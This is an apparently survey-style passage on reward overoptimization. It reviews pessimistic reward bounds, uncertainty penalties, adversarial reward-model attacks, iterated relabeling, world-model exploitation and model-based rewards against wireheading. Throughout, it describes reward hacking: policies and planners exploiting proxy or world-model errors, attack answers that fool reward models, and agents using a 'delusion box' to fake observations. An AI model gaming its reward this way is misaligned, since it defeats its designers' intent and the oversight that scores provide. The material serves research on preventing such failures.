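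Uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's route. If the plausible values of lava range evenly from −10 to 10, their average is zero, and a robot that maximizes average reward will still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximize its worst-case reward across a sample of plausible reward functions. In their simulations, this robot mostly avoided lava that the designer had never considered. It also avoided cells where one sensor indicated a target and the other indicated grass, and chose a target that both sensors indicated.

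The method did much worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target, and the robot calculated its uncertainty from those labels, which no longer showed that the terrain was unfamiliar.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer about uncertain cases. The set of rewards it considers plausible must also include one close to the true reward, or the robot can be certain of the wrong one.

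### Lower bounds from human comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a lower bound for rewards learned from human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. They estimate the weights from the comparisons and construct a confidence region around the estimate. The region is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover often and wide in directions they rarely cover. The pessimistic policy maximizes its average reward under the least favorable weights in the region.

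With n comparisons, this policy falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to

√(d/n) × (how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's features),

apart from terms for the confidence level and regularization. The comparisons need to cover only what the best policy does, and bad answers can go untested.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible actions in which maximizing the ordinary reward estimate falls short by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above 1. The pessimistic policy's shortfall in the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This kind of failure can happen when an answer appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. The ordinary estimate then gives that answer the highest score allowed, and thousands of comparisons between other answers don't correct it.

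Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so a lower bound needs a reference point. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second feature, so the uncertainty about either answer's absolute reward can be unlimited even when the difference between their rewards is well known. Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring rewards relative to the most common features in the data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same difficulty with their robot and got the best results by comparing each plan with typical behavior in training.

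The guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. It also assumes that people choose according to the true reward, apart from random mistakes. If labelers consistently prefer flattery, collecting more comparisons narrows the confidence region around the wrong weights.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number. Hahami and colleagues note that this provides no principled measure of uncertainty, and they argue for models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. The usual alternative is to estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble, but this requires running several models.

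Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one existing reward model. The last layer of the model turns an answer's *embedding*, a list of numbers e that represents the answer, into a score. The uncertainty is

b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the embeddings of all the answers in the training comparisons and b sets the size of the penalty. The result is small if the training data contain many answers with similar embeddings and large if they contain few. Zhang and colleagues prove that this quantity plus a constant limits the reward model's error with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In a test with known true rewards, the estimate tracked the gap between the proxy and true rewards.

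The formula measures how familiar an answer is, so a familiar mistake gets a small penalty. Suppose each kind of answer in the small example has its own direction in the embedding, and the uncertainty is b divided by the square root of one plus the number of training examples of that kind. Suppose also that labelers consistently overrate the exploit, so its score stays at 5. With b = 10, the penalized scores are:

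| Answer | 1,000 training answers | 10,000 training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Good | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Exploit | −2.07 | 1.98 |

With 1,000 training answers, one of them an exploit, the maximizer chooses the good answer and earns 1. With 10,000 training answers, ten of them exploits, it chooses the exploit and earns −10, because the extra data made the exploit familiar without correcting its score.

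Zhang and colleagues also reduce excess caution by applying the worst case to the whole policy instead of to each answer. Penalizing each answer separately can treat the same feature as harmful in one answer and helpful in another. They avoid this by using the same unfavorable last-layer weights for every answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the opposite choice safer for their robot because they approximated the plausible rewards with a small sample, and a single reward function from that sample seldom contained the worst case for every type of terrain.

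### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case reward

Pessimism can also have less of a downside if it guards against regret (the gap to the best achievable reward) instead of low reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two approaches. For each prompt, it allows the average true rewards of all possible answers to differ from their proxy rewards by at most δ in total.

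In the worst case for reward, the policy's most common answer is overrated by the full δ. The policy with the best worst-case reward therefore maximizes

mean proxy reward − δ × (probability of its most common answer).

The worst case for regret is that some answer the policy seldom gives is underrated by δ. The policy with the least worst-case regret maximizes

mean proxy reward − largest value of (proxy reward − δ × probability), taken over all answers.

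With a large δ, both policies spread their probability over many answers, but the regret policy puts more of it on answers with high proxy rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every answer correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the other policy.

When the proxy ranks an exploit first, guarding against regret can do worse than guarding against low reward. In the small example with δ = 15, the policy that guards against regret gives the exploit 53% of the time and earns −5.07, while the policy that guards against low reward gives each answer a third of the time and earns −3. Neither uses the reference policy's probabilities, so neither gives the exploit less often because it is rare under the reference policy.

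Wang and colleagues tested versions of both methods on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's gains over the initial policy at its peak gold score.

| Training method | Gold gain | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
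| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Guarding against low reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The two robust methods moved the policy almost equally far from its starting point and raised the proxy score by almost the same amount, but the regret method raised the gold score nearly twice as much as the other. This suggests that it selected less error instead of merely moving the policy less, although the proxy and gold scores may not be on the same scale. The researchers also tuned the regret method with a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have.

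### When can a planner trust its scores?

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives an exact condition for when optimizing an uncertain score can guarantee a gain. The paper is about robots that plan by searching. At each step, the robot simulates 256 possible plans, which are noisy variations on what a *cloned policy*, a network trained to imitate demonstrations, would do. It scores the plans with a reward model learned from human preferences, averages them with more weight on those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the average.

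Equal weights on all 256 plans serve as the reference policy. Let s be the square root of the chi-squared divergence of the planner's weights from equal weights. It is zero if the planner doesn't search and about 16 if it puts all its weight on the top plan. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans.

Their lemma states that the proxy gain and the true gain differ by at most σs. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit that also justifies chi-squared penalties, and Bakshi and Bose show that no smaller limit is possible. The difference equals σs when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it. If the planner knows only σ, the gain it can guarantee is therefore exactly

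proxy gain − σs.

Their theorem describes the weights that maximize this guarantee. By the same inequality, the proxy gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. This leads to two cases:

- If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain. The best guarantee is zero, which the planner gets by not searching.
- If the errors vary less than the scores, the best weights are those of a chi-squared penalty, which ignores plans below some cutoff score. The planner should search harder until the penalty's strength times s equals σ.

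Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the scores and 0.6 for the errors. If there are many plans and their scores are normally distributed, the best weights are zero for roughly the lower-scoring half. These weights give a proxy gain of 1.23 and an s of 1.42, so the guaranteed gain is 1.23 − 0.6 × 1.42, or about 0.38. Taking the best of 256 plans gives a higher proxy gain, about 2.8, but s is 16, so the guaranteed gain is about −6.8. It falls further with more plans, because s grows as the square root of their number and the top score grows much more slowly.

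The guarantee covers the worst possible errors. If the true returns and errors are instead independent and normally distributed, 64% of any proxy gain is a gain in true return. The best of 256 would then gain about 1.8 in true return and the cautious weights only about 0.8, so caution would lose about 1.0 of true return when the errors are harmless.

The condition can also be stated as a correlation. Preference labels don't fix the scale of the scores, so Bakshi and Bose measure the true return in units that best fit the scores. The errors then vary less than the scores exactly when the scores of the planner's candidate plans correlate positively with their true returns. A planner that assumes an error spread of 0.6 cannot lose on average over the plans it weights if that correlation is at least √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. If the correlation is known exactly, the rule matches the penalty strength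 that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, which earned 0.45 in the small example.

### What hard search did to the robots

Bakshi and Bose tested the planner on simulated robots. The reward models for a cheetah and a one-legged hopper were trained on 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. A robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Its reward models were trained on simulated labels or, for the drawer and plate, on comparisons Bakshi and Bose made without knowing the true returns.

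Harder search usually lowered the true return. In the worst case, the return on the drawer task fell 76%, from 898 for the cloned policy to 216 for a planner that searched hard with a reward model trained on one author's 300 labels. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while the planner opened it in none of its 20 because the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle. With a perfect scorer, the same search earned 1,090, so the failure came from the learned reward.

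Of the reward models Bakshi and Bose trained, the one trained on one author's labels had the highest accuracy on held-out labels, 97%, but was the worst for planning. The author had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and a planner choosing among similar plans depends on the order of close pairs. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

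The correlation between scores and true returns on the planner's own candidates was more informative. On the drawer task, a scorer with 88% held-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07, and hard search with it failed in 9 of 20 runs. Search helped on the window task, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels.

The table compares several remedies by true return. For the arm, it also shows how often the robot succeeded. The learned scorers for the arm used 500 simulated labels unless the table mentions human labels.

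| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
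| Ensemble mean minus its standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Automatic search strength | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The uncertainty penalty in the fifth row worked well on the drawer with simulated labels but failed with human labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest that there are two kinds of failure. With simulated labels, the planner moved the arm to an unfamiliar corner that the scorer overrated. The ensemble members disagreed there, so the penalty could detect the problem. In the other arm failures, the planner kept choosing plans that looked good only until the robot replanned. The penalty had little effect on these confident errors because the members agreed about the plans. Bakshi and Bose present this explanation as their reading of the results, not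 as a proven mechanism.

Overall, the ensemble's disagreement understated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

### Calibrating the uncertainty

The calibrated rule in the last row estimates the error spread from outside evidence. A judge ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. If the scorer orders a share c of them the same way, the estimated correlation is

sin(π(c − ½)),

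provided that the scores and true returns are jointly normal. Agreement on 80 pairs gives a correlation of 0.81 and an error spread of 0.59 times the spread of the scores. Agreement on half the pairs gives a correlation of zero, and the planner doesn't search at all.

With pairs ranked by true return, this was the safest remedy. The arm succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks, but its returns were only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's, so the rule prevented damage on these tasks but gained nothing from search. With human labels, the rule blocked search every time. Its returns were also well below the cloned policy's on the cheetah, but higher on the hopper.

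Bakshi and Bose tested the theorem more directly by giving the rule the true error spread at 2,042 points during the robots' runs. The rule never lost true return relative to equal weights. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its worst losses were between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to meet a bad case. The theorem covers only the choice among plans at one step, so it doesn't guarantee the return of a whole run.

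Calibration cannot detect a bias that the judge shares with the scorer. Suppose the true return and a bias toward smooth-looking movements are independent and have equal variance, and both the scorer and the judge rank plans by the sum of the two. They agree on every pair, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the rule permits unlimited search, even though their scores' correlation with the true return is only 0.71. Independent mistakes by the judge reduce agreement and make the planner more cautious.

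Something similar happened when the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs. The planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched, and it succeeded in all 10. Part of the difference came from ties. Both authors called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge, which left mostly easy pairs and inflated the agreement. After a correction for ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings.

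### Using uncertainty to choose what to label

A penalty makes the policy avoid answers with uncertain rewards, but labeling those answers can show whether they are good. A label that exposes an exploit corrects the proxy, and one that shows an answer is excellent lets the policy start using it. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to compare the pairs of answers whose differences the existing data cover least.

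In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. They keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat the attack.

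The attacks worked on leading reward models, and human judges confirmed that they succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. The attacks seldom transferred from one model to another, which helps explain why a second model could detect them.

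Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement's correlation with the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacking policy's answers. A disagreement penalty therefore adds mostly noise to the scores of ordinary answers, but it is informative about extreme answers. This supports using uncertainty to find training examples instead of subtracting it from every score.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay overoptimization. The whole process took about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

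The new labels also come from an assumption rather than a person. If the second model underrates an unusual but good answer, the method trains the first model to underrate it too. The attack misses any answer that both models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a language-model judge preferred policies trained with adversarially trained reward models. These policies also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL per token, which may explain some of the benefit.

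### Relabeling what the policy produces

Developers can also skip the uncertainty estimate and label whatever the current policy produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

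The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also used more data. The version trained on only the latest round's labels is a better test of whether the source of the labels matters, because it had no more data than the first round. It also avoided the collapse, so labels on the policy's recent answers helped even without an increase in their number.

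Correcting the reward model didn't always fix a policy that had already exploited an earlier version. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy in each round, though this also discards any real progress. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it failed to recover after the second round, partly because its answers had lost much of their variety.

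Bakshi and Bose's robots provide the cleanest comparison of penalties and relabeling, because the total number of labels stayed at 500. They spent half the labels on ordinary data and half on the planner's own behavior. These are the results for hard search on the drawer task:

| Labels | One scorer | Ensemble mean minus its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 on ordinary data | 504 (11/20) | 801 (10/10) |
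| 250 on ordinary data, 250 on the planner's behavior | 834 (8/10) | 975 (10/10) |

The penalty and the relabeling each recovered most of the loss, but neither alone matched the cloned policy's 898. Together they beat it and did about as well as 2,000 ordinary labels. The relabeling corrected scores where the planner was going, and the penalty handled some of the remaining errors. With only the penalty, the robot avoided errors but did no better than imitation.

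Changing which data gets labeled can matter more than adding labels. Bakshi and Bose consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Using Zhu and colleagues' bound, they show that the number of labels sufficient to guarantee a gain grows in proportion to how much more the planner's candidates vary than the labeled data. With 2,000 ordinary labels, search became safe on the drawer task but still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

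Both relabeling experiments used simulated labelers that judged by the same standard as the final evaluation, so they couldn't reveal a bias in the labels. With human labels, Bakshi and Bose combined both authors' 500 comparisons of ordinary drawer data, and hard search did no better than with one author's 300. They did not test human labels on the planner's own behavior.

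## Does a learned world model protect the proxy or become a second proxy?

A learned world model protects the proxy when people use the model to inspect a system's likely behavior and correct the score before the system acts. But when a developer optimizes a policy inside the model, the policy can exploit the model's mistakes as well as the proxy's.

A world model usually gives a probability for each state that could follow an action. Developers most often use those predictions to train a policy or to plan, which reduces the need for real data but isn't meant to correct the proxy. They can also define the reward in terms of the states the model infers instead of what the system's sensors report, so that the system gains nothing by tampering with its sensors. Finally, they can ask people to judge simulated behavior, which can expose errors in a learned reward before they cause harm.

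### Two errors in one score

When the proxy scores a plan's predicted outcome, the score can be wrong because the proxy misjudges the outcome or because the model predicts the wrong one. Let a plan's *model error* be the proxy score of its predicted outcome minus the proxy score of its real outcome. Then

**predicted gain = true gain + selected proxy error + selected model error,**

where each term is the rise in an average from the reference policy to the optimized one.

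To see how the two errors interact, suppose each of the three answers in the small example is now a plan with an outcome, and a planner always chooses the plan with the highest predicted score. The faulty proxy gives the exploit's real outcome a score of 5, and the corrected proxy gives it −10.

| Proxy | World model's prediction for the exploit | Exploit's predicted score | Plan chosen | True reward | Selected proxy error | Selected model error |
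|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Accurate | 5 | Exploit | −10 | 14.985 | 0 |
| Corrected | Accurate | −10 | Good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | An excellent outcome | 5 | Exploit | −10 | 0 | 14.985 |
| Faulty | An ordinary outcome | 0 | Good | 1 | −0.015 | 0.005 |

The planner chooses the exploit when the proxy is faulty and the model is accurate, or when the proxy is correct but the model predicts an excellent outcome for the exploit. In the last row, the proxy is faulty, but the model wrongly predicts an ordinary outcome for the exploit, so the planner doesn't choose it. Making this model more accurate would lower the true reward from 1 to −10.

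### Why any imperfect model can misrank policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. One of the two can be the real environment. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards applied to world models, and the main theorem is also similar to theirs. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, two models are exploitable unless one gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, so restricting the policies to either set doesn't avoid the problem.

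Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. A change in one transition probability can affect how often the policy visits every later state, so value is not linear in those probabilities. The new proof instead uses how value changes with the policy. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a *gradient*, the direction in which it increases fastest.

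If the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. The models then rank the original and changed policies in opposite order. If the gradients point the same way throughout even a small region, they do so everywhere because these functions are smooth, and the models rank all policies identically.

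Every case of model exploitation has an equivalent case of reward hacking. Suppose policy A is better than policy B in the real environment, but the world model ranks B higher. Now keep the real environment but replace the reward for each state-action pair with how often B visits it minus how often A does, with later visits counting for less. This new reward also ranks B above A, so it produces the same error as the world model.

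The converse is false, because some proxy errors can't be corrected by improving the world model. Suppose the true reward pays 1 for every left turn and the proxy pays 1 for every right turn. The true reward ranks always turning left above always turning right, and the proxy ranks them the other way around. No change to the world model can reverse either ranking, because neither reward depends on where the turns lead.

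The paper also corrects Skalse and colleagues' more encouraging theorem, that every finite set of policies has a useful imperfect proxy that never reverses a ranking. The theorem requires that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it. Even with this condition, there is no similar guarantee for world models. In the paper's counterexample, three policies have the same order under every possible model, so no model gives a different but safe ranking. A planner could not go wrong there, so the example limits the theory without showing exploitation.

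### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The theorem counts even trivial misrankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* excludes these by counting a reversal only if the two policies' values differ by more than a tolerance ε under each model. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The learned model's error, δ, is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions over all states and actions.

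How far ahead rewards matter depends on the discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps.

The proof uses an existing result called the *simulation lemma*. At an effective horizon of h, a policy's value can differ between the two models by at most

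h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

which is 11 − 10 = 1 in this case. For both models to favor opposite policies by more than 1, the differences for the two policies would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible.

Suppose one action keeps a system in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while another has a 1% chance each time of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, always taking the safe action has a value of 11, and always taking the risky one has a value of 10. A world model that swaps the two actions' effects reverses these values, so the risky action looks better.

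The simulation lemma also limits the damage from planning. If the model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most 1, the policy with the highest estimate earns at most 2 less than the best policy. This assumes that the reward is correct, so a planner within the safe horizon can still exploit the proxy.

Longer horizons require much more accurate models. At the same tolerance, a safe horizon of 21 steps requires an error of 0.0025, a quarter as large, and one of 100 steps requires about 0.0001. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, good average accuracy doesn't establish a safe horizon. If a model predicts with certainty one transition that can never happen, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 2 steps, however accurate it is elsewhere.

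The formula can also greatly overestimate how large a reversal could be for a particular model. For two exploitable pairs of models in the paper, with an effective horizon of 10, it gave upper limits of 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

### Training inside the model

The best-known demonstration of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018). They showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated from its own learned model, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in the survey *World Models*. In one test, the agent learned to dodge fireballs in a simulated level of the video game Doom. A *temperature* setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

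At low temperatures, the imagined monsters rarely fired, so the agent survived for a long time in the "dream" but did badly in the real game. Raising the temperature made the dream harder, which lowered the dream score and raised the real one, though too much randomness lowered the real score again. When the real score rose, the selected error, which is the gap between predicted and true gain, must have fallen by more than the dream score did. Randomness helped because the agent could no longer depend on one mistake in the model.

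Later methods limit how much a policy depends on the model's predictions. MBPO (2019) uses imagined sequences, or *rollouts*, that start from a state in the recorded data and last only a few steps, so prediction errors have little time to accumulate. MOPO and MOReL (both 2020) adapt this approach to training without new real data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes MOPO as lowering the predicted reward where an ensemble of world models disagrees, and MOReL as ending a rollout when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Both penalize predicted outcomes for uncertainty, so they too miss errors that every model in the ensemble shares.

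Short rollouts do not bring MBPO within the safe horizon, because the formula concerns how far ahead rewards count, and in MBPO they count long after the rollout ends. MBPO accounts for rewards after the last imagined step with a learned *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given state and can also be wrong.

### Errors beyond the last imagined step

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the world model is perfect. They replaced the learned model in the standard training procedure for simulated robots with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. Uncertainty about the dynamics was then zero, so every penalty based on it disappeared and all the penalty methods became identical. If errors in the world model had been the main problem, performance should have improved.

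The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with RAVL, Sims and colleagues' alternative. A score of 100 means expert performance. The datasets differ in the skill of the policies that produced them.

| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
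| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's scores collapsed on five of the six Hopper and Walker2d datasets and fell by 31% on the sixth. They barely changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

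Sims and colleagues trace the failure to *edge-of-reach states*, which a rollout can reach on its last step but never earlier. Training adjusts the value of each state using the reward received there plus the estimated value of the next state. An edge-of-reach state only ever appears as the next state, so training uses its estimated value to adjust others but never corrects that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to the states that lead there, and the policy starts to move toward the edge-of-reach states.

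They confirmed this in a simple environment where an agent moves around a plane and receives a reward that depends on its position. Rollouts used the exact dynamics but lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose at first, but the estimated values then grew without limit, and the final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of states over the course of training, solved the problem completely.

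Evidence from the robots also suggests that the error came from the value estimates. Errors in predicted rewards could explain the estimated values only if those rewards were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards.

Shortening rollouts therefore relocates some of the pressure. The world model's errors have less time to build up, but the policy depends more on value estimates that nothing corrects. The usual uncertainty penalties hide this problem because world models tend to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely to be. As the world model improves, the penalties shrink, and so does the protection they happen to provide.

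RAVL addresses the value error directly by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate. The value functions disagree most at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest estimate reduces the value of those states the most. RAVL scored highly with both learned and true dynamics. Sims and colleagues caution that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Where the dynamics are harder to learn, a method may need to handle errors in both the model and the value function.

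### A planner with a small prediction gap

In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), a planner seems not to have exploited its world model. At each step, the planner takes five action sequences from a learned policy and improves each slightly by following the gradient of its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation of the world model on one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. They think this is probably because the planning horizon was short and the planner replanned at every step, which let it respond to what actually happened. The search also used only 75 evaluations of the world model per step, compared with 120,000 for two earlier planners, so it had far fewer chances to find an overrated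 plan.

In tests on other tasks, increasing the planning horizon or the number of optimization steps sometimes lowered performance. Spieler and Behnke suspect that errors in the world model are the cause, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the one used in training.

Value estimates also mattered. When a simulated dog had to run, returns were much lower in episodes where several value functions disagreed more, with rank correlations of −0.80 to −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the actual error in the estimates, at 0.46 to 0.68. The planner penalizes this disagreement, but when a system's value estimates were already good, removing the penalty made little difference on three of four tasks and improved the result on the fourth.

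A small gap between predicted and actual returns is evidence only of low model error. Both returns use the same proxy reward, so an error in the proxy would raise them equally. In the first row of the small example's table, the predicted and actual scores are both 5, but the true reward is −10.

### Rewards defined on the model's states

A world model can also supply the quantities that the reward measures. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau had described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that an agent whose reward depends on its observations will use the box, because the box guarantees the maximum reward and acting in the real environment doesn't.

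Hibbard's agent infers a model of the environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates its reward from the states of that model. False observations would make the model less accurate, which would make it harder for the agent to bring about states with high reward.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable holds its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it observes the variable, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has a 50% chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

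Hibbard argues from two such examples and offers no general proof. His argument also depends on an unpredictable environment. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has already learned an accurate model no longer needs its observations and has no reason to protect them.

This approach moves the possibility of error from the sensors to the model. Designers must specify the reward before the agent has learned its model, so they describe what they want and rely on the agent to find it in the model. Hibbard's example is a reward of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy. The agent must identify both the person and his health in a model it built itself, and the designers' description may match nothing or, in principle, the wrong thing. Hibbard accepts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model cause errors in the reward. Even without serious errors, the reward only approximates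 what the designers intended, because the agent learns its model from limited experience with limited computing power.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) questions how general the protection is, giving an example of a reward defined on states that directly favors self-delusion. The paper also defines a narrower class of rewards, which depend on the state but not on whether the agent is deluding itself. Hibbard considers these different in spirit from his own, but the paper notes that a similar argument for protection seems to apply to both. Hibbard's method is therefore best seen as removing one incentive to tamper with sensors, under conditions that designers have to check. It reduces selected error only if the agent's model is harder to mislead than its sensors.

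### Showing people behavior before it happens

A model's predictions are less dangerous when a person sees them before the system acts on them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present ReQueST, a method that first trains a world model on data from random behavior. ReQueST then uses the model to generate imagined behavior and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of reward models learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

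ReQueST searches for four kinds of behavior to show the user:

- behavior on which the reward models disagree most
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be an exploit
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states to the training data
- behavior unlike anything the user has already labeled.

A planner searches for the highest predicted reward to choose an action. Here the same search is used to choose a question for the user instead. In the small example, it finds the rare exploit immediately, and the user's label can correct the proxy before anyone is harmed. It also finds confident errors, which a search for disagreement would miss.

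The user can judge imagined behavior only if it is realistic. ReQueST therefore maximizes

usefulness of the question + λ × log-probability of the behavior under the world model.

When λ is zero, the search can produce sequences that would never occur and make no sense to the user. When λ is very large, it produces only ordinary behavior and may never show an exploit. The penalty for improbable behavior therefore involves the same tradeoff as a KL penalty, but it limits the sequences shown to the user instead of the final policy.

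Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on image classification, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Earlier methods recognized none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The simulated users already knew the correct labels, so the results don't show how well people would judge unfamiliar imagined behavior.

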